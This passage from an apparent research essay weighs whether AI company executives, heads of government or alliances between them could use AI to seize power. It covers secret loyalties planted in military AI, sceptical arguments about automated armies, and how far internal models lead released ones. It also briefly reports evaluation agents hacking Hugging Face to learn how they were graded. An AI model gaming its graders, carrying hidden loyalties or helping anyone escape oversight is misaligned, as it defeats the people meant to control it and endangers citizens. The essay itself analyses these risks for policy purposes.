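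But Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass its first serious law to control the East India Company, and a century to end the Company's rule. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company. Britain could wait safely because the Company's soldiers were in India and could not threaten London. An AI company that could develop weapons in months would give its government far less time. The rebellion that ended the Company's rule began with soldiers refusing to obey, which AI systems trained to be loyal might never do.

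### How executives rank the dangers

Of the heads of frontier AI companies, Amodei has most explicitly ranked who might use AI to seize power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he worries most about those who have good access to AI, already hold political power or have a history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first. Democracies that are competitive in AI are second, because they may need powerful AI for defence and could turn it on their own people. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres are third, and AI companies are fourth.

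Amodei regards companies as a real danger because they control data centres, know best how to use their models and in some cases reach huge numbers of people every day. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what a company would have to build to run an AI dictatorship would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. This is close to the reason nonplus gives. Amodei adds that a company might still try to influence its own users on a large scale, which would require neither an army nor anyone's permission.

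Amodei's ranking is useful mostly for its reasoning, because as an AI executive he has an interest in placing his own industry last. Placing China first also suits an American AI company, because it strengthens the argument for American companies to stay ahead. On the other hand, he didn't have to include AI companies at all.

Altman ranked the risks less clearly. He worried in an August 2026 podcast interview that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*. He thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because people who are frightened enough may want to trade a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who has called for more government regulation. If Altman is right, measures to prevent an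 AI catastrophe could give control of AI to a very small number of officials or companies that officials trust.

Two months later, Altman was reportedly more willing to involve governments. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes an internal briefing at OpenAI on three ways the development of superintelligence might end:

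- An international body inspects the leading developers and audits their models before release, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities.
- The main laboratories merge or pool their research in one international consortium, which supplies models to the countries that take part.
- One developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which rivals depend.

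Altman reportedly favours the first, called the third terrible, and told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. These are second-hand accounts of a private meeting, so the details may be unreliable. If they are accurate, Altman takes the possibility of a dominant company seriously enough to brief employees on it, and he would rather have governments check the companies than let one company win. That doesn't mean he thinks executives are more dangerous than presidents, since an international body would also limit what any single government could do.

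### When a government's advantages might fail

The argument that heads of government are likelier to seize power depends on the state noticing a threat and still being able to act on it. AI could make both harder.

Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If a legislature spent 90 days on hearings about a company, each of the company's AI systems could do between seven and a half and 90 years of thinking in that time. Checks and balances developed over centuries among people who thought at about the same speed, and nobody knows how well they would work against an opponent this much faster.

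The company would still have to build the factories in Forethought's drone story, however. Officials would see them going up but might not recognise a threat. A company on its way to overpowering a state would earn more money, build more data centres and sell more to the armed forces, but so would one that was merely successful. A president may even welcome its growth, especially if the country is racing a rival.

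Secret loyalties in AI models could turn a state's military power against it. If an executive made his company's models secretly loyal to him, and that loyalty spread to the models that design military software, every robot the military bought would add to his forces while appearing to add to the president's.

A careful government can reduce this risk. Forethought recommends that it buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second rule would also restrain the president, so a president who wants loyal robots has a reason to resist it. Forethought also suggests that a head of state could ask AI which systems would help him stage a coup. He would have to trust that AI, which might come from the same company as the systems it recommends.

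The historical record is also somewhat weaker evidence about coups that use AI, because past coups needed human followers. Soldiers and officials usually obey an incumbent out of habit and because the law requires it, and they have no such reason to obey the head of a software company. But if an executive controlled the training of robots, he could make them obey him without the legitimacy that Amodei thinks companies lack, at least while he was taking power. He might not need many robots, since the coup in Dahomey took only 60 soldiers.

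But human followers have also restrained presidents. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the legislators had succeeded partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

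Yoon already had the authority to send troops to the National Assembly, so replacing the half-hearted soldiers with obedient robots might have been enough to change the result. An executive in Seoul with an equally obedient model would first have had to get it into the army's robots, or build robots of his own, to attempt the same thing.

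## The case that executives and political leaders would act together

An AI executive might have the obedient AI systems that Yoon lacked, but not the army he had. By combining the two, a president and a company leader could get further than either could alone. An alliance of this kind is one of the two largest routes to seizing power in nonplus's estimates.

### What each partner would bring

The company would bring its best model and the staff who can change whom the model obeys. A president could nationalise a company to get these, but its researchers might resign or talk to the press, and the legislature might object. A willing chief executive could sell the government the same thing under an ordinary contract. If Rozenshtein is right that human limitations have constrained presidential power, a president might value this product more than anything else the government buys.

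A company acting alone would have to get past its own government, but a government that was part of the plan would not want to stop it. The president would bring force, legal cover and protection from rivals. He could drop an antitrust case against the company, speed up permits for its data centres and refuse its competitors the same favours. He could classify its work, making it a crime for employees to talk about it. An American president could also pardon the company's executives for federal offences.

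Executives and political leaders would also have some of the same opponents. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* argues that large technology companies and populist politicians both stand to gain from weaker democratic oversight. Courts can block company mergers and presidential decrees, so weaker courts would help both groups even if they disagreed about everything else.

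### Why they might betray each other

This alliance would have drawbacks for both partners. The president would come to depend on AI that someone else had trained, and he would be protecting a company that might become strong enough to defy him. The executive would lose some independence, and probably some staff and foreign customers. He would also depend on one politician staying in power, since a hostile successor could cancel his company's contracts and investigate him.

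No court would enforce a deal between a president and an AI executive to seize power, so each would have to trust the other or keep some hold over him. The president could turn on the executive once he had the model's weights, enough chips and enough engineers to run them. Automated AI research would make that easier, because he would need fewer of the company's human experts. The executive could build a secret loyalty to himself into the president's robots, so that they obeyed the president only until the executive told them otherwise. The president could ask a rival company to inspect the robots, but he would then be letting a third party in on the plot. Both men would have good reason to worry about each other, since insiders have overthrown dictators far more often than popular uprisings have.

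Even suggesting a coup would be dangerous, because a president could have an executive arrested for it and an executive could tell the newspapers if the president suggested one. They are therefore more likely to drift into a partnership by trading legal favours than to plan one.

### Elections that decide very little

In a scenario Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue but a few oligarchs decide policy. It involves no coup and perhaps no plan. Small groups inside each party choose the candidates, and they gradually automate this work with biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the people who get nominated are those who approve of what the companies are doing. By then nobody has a job, and voters depend on handouts from the state. The oligarchs can also influence what people think about questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

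Hadshar expects the winners to include AI companies and their home governments. These organisations would compete by turning public opinion against their opponents and by giving others something they want in exchange for being left alone. A handful of people might end up in control if the gaps in capability were large and a few insiders won the power struggles within each organisation. In a milder version, a fairly broad set of organisations would hold power, but elections would still not matter much. Qureshi, who interviewed her, suggests that whether elections matter at all may become more important than who wins them.

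Tax revenue could also align the interests of governments and AI companies. Hadshar compares AI to oil, which by her rough figures supplies 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy and the others are not. That may be because Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, or because it depends on oil less. If the second explanation is right, a government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would have more reason to please them than to please voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could become self-reinforcing without anyone coordinating it, as companies use their economic power to shape policy and public opinion in ways that bring them more economic power.

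Qureshi objected in the interview that people who had fought for the vote would not give it up, and that retired and unemployed people are politically represented today. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but thought it could stop affecting important decisions. Her account of nominations fits the United States less well, because most American candidates have to win a primary, so a company would need to sway many voters as well as a party committee. She also said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. So the present ties between companies and politicians can show how a partnership might start, without establishing that her scenario is under way.

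### How close the two sides were in 2025 and 2026

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, Altman appeared at the White House with Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. According to Just Security, Trump introduced their joint venture, Stargate, as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Scientific American reported that the partners planned to spend the money over four years, including about $100 billion immediately. Trump promised to help through emergency declarations. The investors were to provide the money, so Trump was mainly offering publicity and help with building.

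Within a day, Musk said publicly that the partners didn't have the money. He was then in effect running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut federal spending, and owned a competitor of OpenAI. Trump stood by the project, so an AI executive with a government role could not stop the president from favouring a rival.

Musk still came closer to state power than any other AI executive. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it to help Trump, and DOGE's staff gained access to data and payment systems across the federal government. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and on 5 June he and Trump fell out in public over Trump's tax and spending bill. After Trump threatened to cancel his government contracts, Musk threatened to withdraw the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts, but he backed down within hours. Tesla lost about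 $150 billion in market value that day.

Trump didn't carry out his threat either. His administration reviewed the contracts of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and decided it could not do without most of them, according to the Wall Street Journal. In July the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. By 29 September 2026 Musk was speaking to reporters at the White House while Trump listened, as shown in a photograph published with Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* (2026). So partners who need each other can make up even after public threats. But the government needed Musk for his rockets, and it could get AI from several other suppliers.

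OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025. The four contracts together were worth at most $800 million, less than a thousandth of the annual defence budget. That June, the Army made executives from OpenAI and Meta lieutenant colonels in its reserve. YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn't the Machines. It's Money, Power and Impunity* (2026), a sharply critical article, puts the federal contracts of the companies that signed the White House safety agreement in the billions. Some of that money presumably pays for rockets and cloud computing, so the total is a poor measure of how much the government depends on frontier models.

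Executives and political leaders have often been on bad terms. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on the military use of Claude. In September, Altman and Amodei called for AI development to slow down while Trump wanted to race ahead of China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Later that month, Trump and the companies' executives signed a "morally binding" safety agreement. Görgen (2026) criticises the agreement in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* for giving no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Trump seems to be dealing with several competing companies rather than a single partner.

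### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors also tried to influence Congress by giving to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Musk alone spent more than three times as much in 2024.

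The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

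Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

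The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in November's closest races lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on one of them, a Senate candidate in South Carolina. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

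An executive who wants political protection may find it easier to win over one president than a majority of Congress. In 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which suited Leading the Future. Trump had opposed AI regulation since his first week back in office, so the donation may not have caused the order.

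### Who would be the senior partner

Rulers have often defeated rich men who challenged them. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and head of the oil company Yukos. He funded opposition parties and confronted President Vladimir Putin on television about corruption. That October, armed agents arrested him on his plane in Siberia. Courts convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and the state sold off Yukos's main oil-producing business, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. He spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him.

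China needed less force to deal with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who also controlled the payments company Ant Group. In October 2020 he gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange halted Ant's share sale, which would have raised about $37 billion. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. Alibaba is now one of China's main AI developers, and its managers probably remember what happened to Ma.

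But business leaders have sometimes been the stronger side. Boris Yeltsin began 1996 far behind in Russia's presidential race. A group of bankers, including Khodorkovsky, helped pay for his campaign, and the main television channels supported it. After he won, one of the bankers, Vladimir Potanin, became first deputy prime minister, and the businessman Boris Berezovsky got a post on the Security Council. Their influence faded once Putin took firm control of the state, and Berezovsky fled abroad in 2000.

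In Georgia, Bidzina Ivanishvili has lasted longer. He founded a party, won the 2012 election and served as prime minister for about a year, and observers widely believe he kept directing the government after he left. His fortune in 2012 was worth more than a third of Georgia's annual output, a share that in the United States today would be over $10 trillion.

These businessmen gained power over a government that was short of money and unpopular, or over a small country. The United States is large and solvent, so an American president would probably be the senior partner today. AI could change this by making the government unable to replace its supplier. Russia could run Yukos's oil fields without Khodorkovsky. But if an army came to depend on one company's AI, as Cotra fears, and no other model was nearly as capable, the government could seize the company's data centres and still not know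 whose orders the AI followed.

The story of Apex AI in 80,000 Hours' problem profile shows what this might look like. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes, and Apex wants to merge with its competitor Paradox, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the merger, but the proposal fails after economic models from the joint council of officials and executives predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and cause the economy to collapse. The council's AI subtly favours Apex, but less advanced models can't detect this. The president still commands the army but has no reliable way to learn that he should use it.

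A president could avoid this position by using several suppliers and keeping staff who can test their models, but would have to start early. Hadshar worries that armies will adopt AI slowly for years and then rush, without having learned to vet it properly.

### Ordinary lobbying, or a step towards seizing power

Most of these dealings have an ordinary explanation. Every large industry lobbies and funds campaigns, and governments have always bought from private companies. The AI super PACs largely copied one that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Blocking those rules may be bad policy, but a later Congress could reverse it, so it is not the entrenched power that Stead and Hobbs define as extreme. The industry's losses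 in November suggest that the United States is far from that kind of entrenchment.

The ordinary explanation fits the events of 2025 and 2026 better. It doesn't rule out a later power grab, because a partnership that began with legal favours and ended in a power grab would look much the same at first. Secrecy does little to distinguish the two. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. But donors to many American causes hide their names, usually for reasons unrelated to seizing power.

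It would be more worrying if a company trained government AI to obey illegal orders from the president or the company, if a contract left the army unable to switch suppliers, or if prosecutors pursued a favoured company's rivals but not the company itself. A company that helped a president postpone an election or ignore a court would have gone well beyond lobbying, whatever it got in return.

Outsiders might not find out about some of this in time. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require a company to retain no data and that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how officials use AI. A company could therefore help a president break the law without its own leaders knowing.

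## The case that company insiders could not seize power at all

A secret loyalty, a private army of drones or an alliance with a president would help an executive only if AI could control force in the physical world. Sceptics doubt that company insiders will gain such control. They rarely call a takeover impossible, but they argue that a plot would face so many obstacles, most of them physical and slow to overcome, that it would probably fail or be obvious long before it succeeded.

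### What it would take to capture an army

Jake Steckler once commanded an American military unit and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The US armed forces have more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and hundreds of warships. People operate this equipment, which is generally physically guarded and not connected to the internet.

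Steckler writes about rogue AI, which acts against the wishes of the people who are supposed to control it. He thinks it could defeat an army by taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting military and political leaders to order their forces to stand down.

Company insiders could use AI to take over a military's weapons only if the armed forces first replaced much of their equipment with technology that is still theoretical. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots and use narrow AI instead of frontier models. Someone has to switch on the small ones by hand, and crews launch larger ones from catapults. Militaries also replace old equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

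Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks it very unlikely that all of them would be overcome. Suppose, for illustration, that each of his three routes had five independent obstacles, and that AI had an even chance of overcoming each one. Each route would then succeed about 3 percent of the time, and at least one of the three would succeed about 9 percent of the time. The obstacles are probably not independent, though. A war that pushed an army to buy autonomous weapons quickly might also push it to test them less. So this argument is stronger against any one detailed scenario than against the whole set of them.

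### What changes when a person gives the orders

Steckler's points about equipment apply to human plotters too. Even with the world's best hacking AI, a chief executive would still have to get past the guards at the hangars and find crews for the helicopters.

His other points are weaker when applied to people. He says that a rogue AI would have to want power, but an executive would supply that motive. He also says people would have to be careless enough to give the AI the means. An executive could get some of the means through ordinary business, by selling software to the army or hiring people to switch on the drones. A rogue AI that wanted weapons factories would have to take them over or talk people into helping, while a company can buy land and build factories openly, at least until it starts making weapons.

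An executive would also struggle to persuade an army to stand down, since soldiers have no duty to obey him. Threatening to use nuclear weapons would be harder still. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on political decisions. In late 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. If governments keep to that agreement, an executive could not gain control of a nuclear arsenal by corrupting software alone. He would need the help of the president, or of someone who could impersonate or coerce the president.

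Steckler's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an executive acting alone could seize power soon, but it does little to rule out a coup by a president, who already commands the helicopters and their crews.

### Why a capable AI may have little power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. Faster research speeds up only the invention of new methods. Companies must still turn those methods into products, and people and organisations are slow to change how they work to use them.

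Electricity did not clearly raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let unreliable cars learn from their mistakes on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the capability-reliability gap and think it also holds back AI agents.

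AI systems can become more reliable. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks that unreliability protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, but that this protection won't last. Unreliable AI would be an especially serious problem for someone plotting a coup. They couldn't rehearse against a real army, and they would usually go to prison if the coup failed, whereas a company can withdraw a faulty product and try again.

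Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system might be very good at planning and still control no money, machines or officials. They would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power than rely on making powerful systems well-behaved. Their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion argued similarly that having the best model on a server inside a laboratory isn't enough for a company, because putting it to use in an army or a government involves so much friction.

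This is a better argument against AI seizing power for itself than against a person using AI to seize it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, and one of those people could be the plotter. Company staff can limit what an AI system may do, but a chief executive may be able to lift those limits. He still couldn't make banks, ministries and armies adopt his systems any faster, and many of them would have to adopt the systems before he could control a country through its software.

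Slow adoption of AI also has a drawback for defenders. AI companies use their own products much sooner than most organisations do, so a company could automate most of its work while the agencies meant to watch it still rely on people reading documents. The army would be hard to hack, but the government might be slow to understand what the company was doing.

### How the argument has held up in 2026

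Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A plotter would have to forecast how generals, judges and rival companies would react to him. If AI were no better at this than a good team of analysts, a government with such a team could forecast those reactions as well as he could, even if his AI were far better at hacking.

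The prediction about persuasion matters less than it may seem, because a company that wanted influence could offer people something they wanted, such as cheap services or campaign money, instead of talking them into harming themselves.

AI agents also became better at hacking than Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in such fields, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. An insider's main advantages also come before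 release, so the last admission weakens the case that slow adoption will stop him.

They still think the incidents support their view that warnings will arrive early. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. But the agents had attacked another company, whereas an executive who planted a secret loyalty in an internal model would have no outside victim at first and could limit what investigators saw.

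There is little sign yet that ordinary people are adopting AI in an unprecedented way. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but a plot to seize power would depend much more on how AI companies and armies use AI than on how households do.

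AI that improves itself would be the hardest test of their argument. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it, but said they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He thought his framework would hold unless something like self-improvement broke the pattern, and he was not very worried about that. He may be right that faster research would not by itself get robots into an army, but it could help one company pull far ahead of those that might otherwise stop it.

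### Whether rival companies would stop a plot

Competition between AI companies adds another obstacle. If several companies have models of similar strength, none of them has exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. A government could use one company's AI to look for flaws that another company's AI might exploit, or to test the other company's military software for secret loyalties. A company that tried to blackmail its customers would lose many of them to its competitors.

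Rivals also have a selfish reason to expose each other. When OpenAI's partners announced Stargate, Musk said publicly within a day that they didn't have the money. He would presumably report evidence that Altman was planning a coup at least as quickly. Researchers also often move between companies, and some take knowledge of their old employer's practices with them, even if contracts forbid them to share details.

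This check has worked well in public disputes about money, but a secret plot would be harder for competitors to see. They can test a model that anyone can buy, but they normally can't inspect one that its developer uses only internally, or read the orders that a chief executive gives it. Staff who change jobs might tell them about a plot, though fewer people would know about one that relied on AI instead of staff.

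A rival company that found the plot could warn the government and offer its own AI for defence, but it could not arrest anyone. Competition therefore helps mostly by giving the state information and other AI systems to use. It would help less if the state was part of the plot, since a president could threaten the rival that complained or offer it a share of the government's contracts.

Competition could also tempt an executive to act before a rival does. Buying from several companies isn't enough on its own, which is one reason to give auditors and government bodies the independent access Forethought proposes. A government that bought from three companies but couldn't test their systems would be much less protected than one with its own experts.

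The protection rivals offer also depends on how far the leading company is ahead of the next. Cotra argues that this gap could matter far more if AI sped up research.

### What would change if armies automated

People who worry about AI-enabled coups can accept nearly everything Steckler says about today's equipment, because they expect armies to replace it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI to take over more of the thinking in war. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, describes his worry about a "battlefield singularity", when fighting becomes too fast and complex for people to follow. Armies may not want to remove people from decisions, but an army that keeps them could lose to one that doesn't.

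The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on each side. Ukraine made very few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and built about two million in 2024, so armies can adopt a new weapon quickly when they are desperate. But people flew nearly all of those drones. An executive who had corrupted their software could perhaps have made many of them crash, but that would not have put them under the executive's command.

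A plotter wouldn't need to control all 750 overseas bases, because a small force can be enough, as it was in Dahomey. If autonomous systems guarded the main government buildings, controlling those systems would matter far more than controlling the tanks in Germany or Korea. But the tank crews could still resist afterwards, so an executive with no legal claim to rule would have to convince them that he had already won, or keep enough autonomous weapons to defeat them.

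A company leader could also avoid the army. Cotra worries about a government that depends on one company, and Hadshar worries about elections that decide very little. In both cases, nobody takes power by force. Steckler's obstacles do not apply to these cases, but slow adoption does, because a government can depend on a company's AI only after it has built that AI into its work.

### Which comes first

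The disagreement is partly about whether AI research will speed up before or after armies automate. To seize power through an automated army, an executive would need a large lead over rival companies while the army relied on AI that his company could influence. If research speeds up soon, while people still operate the army's equipment, he might have far better AI than anyone else but no military robots to command, and his lead might disappear before the army bought any. If it speeds up after armies have automated, he could have both the lead and the robots. Slow military adoption therefore protects a country only if the leading company loses its advantage before the army automates.

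A company that built its own weapons would not have to wait for the army, but it would have to build factories and robots much faster than companies do now, and before the government decided to stop it. Forethought thinks AI could greatly speed up this work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world testing and slow-moving institutions to limit the pace. AI progress in mathematics or programming does not show who is right, because those tasks don't involve building factories. Better evidence would be how long a company takes to turn a new robot design into thousands of reliable machines, and whether that time falls sharply as its AI improves.

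The most telling evidence about the armed forces would be how many weapons can move and fire without a crew, and whether the forces defending the capital can still fight without those weapons. An army that bought many AI planning tools could still be hard to take over, because officers could reject a plan and crews could refuse to carry it out. A much smaller purchase of armed robots could be more dangerous if one system controlled them all and nobody nearby could switch them off.

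## How far ahead insiders' models are, and who may use them

An executive who wanted to use AI against a government would need better AI than the government could get from anyone else. The executive's company would have to be ahead of its rivals, and its internal models would have to be ahead of the ones it sells. Outsiders can only estimate these leads roughly, because they usually don't see a model until it is on sale.

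### From first use to release

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a model, but OpenAI has given some dates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how its researchers use AI, describes experiments with Astra-class models from about 20 July. The company released Astra on 3 September, going by the dates in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. So insiders had some version of the model at least six weeks before the public did. The gap was probably longer, since training must have begun earlier, but the first versions were presumably weaker than the one OpenAI released.

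Safety problems can add to the delay. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent in completing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By mid-November customers could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other models may never be released. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release mainly carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about models too powerful ever to release. If companies withhold models because of such fears, only insiders will have the most dangerous ones. But those models may also be the hardest for a plotter to trust. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed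 "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are further evidence of what AI companies' internal models can do. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned a central assumption about how hard a classic logic problem is. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, 24 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found that solution too. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for three weeks by then, so Anthropic may already have been using a stronger model internally.

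A famous proof doesn't show how much stronger insiders' models are than released ones, because a company can also get better results by running more copies of a model for longer. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few customers could afford to run that many agents even with the same model, so insiders would keep part of their advantage after its release.

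Some outsiders get access early or on special terms. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply for it. Its underlying model is the same as that of Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in those two fields. OpenAI has similar programmes, Daybreak and Rosalind, for vetted security experts and life scientists. In November, The Quantum Insider reported that the start-up Physical Superintelligence had used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing. So company leaders are not always the only people with access to unreleased models. But the company chooses its partners, and an executive planning to seize power could exclude anyone likely to notice.

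### The gap between companies

The leading companies' public models are similar in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equaled roughly four months of progress. But eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had about tied it, so much of the apparent lead may just reflect different release dates.

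A government that didn't want to rely on any of these companies could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for defence against a plot.

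The delay before release adds to these gaps. If a leading company's staff get its models six weeks before customers do, they are about four and a half months ahead of people using the best open-weight model, and perhaps eight months ahead in hacking. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't seem large enough to let them overpower a state.

None of these figures compares one company's internal models with another's. Two companies could sell similarly capable models while one kept a much better model for itself. Withholding it would mean giving up revenue, which is a reason to expect short delays before release for now. That reason would weaken if the model became more valuable for AI research than for sale.

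### How much of the research AI does

AI already does a substantial share of that research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation.

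OpenAI gave newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

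People still choose what to work on. OpenAI reported in a September post that very little of its agents' output was high-level planning, and that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An executive would therefore have found it difficult to run a secret research project with AI alone in 2026.

It is harder to say how much faster research has become. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out the gains from AI labour. He thinks such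 a shortage could still slow progress later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

Much larger speed-ups are possible in theory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, at least ten times the usual pace. The paper's argument covers technology in general, and it predicts slower progress where experiments are expensive or slow.

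### What a three-month lead is worth

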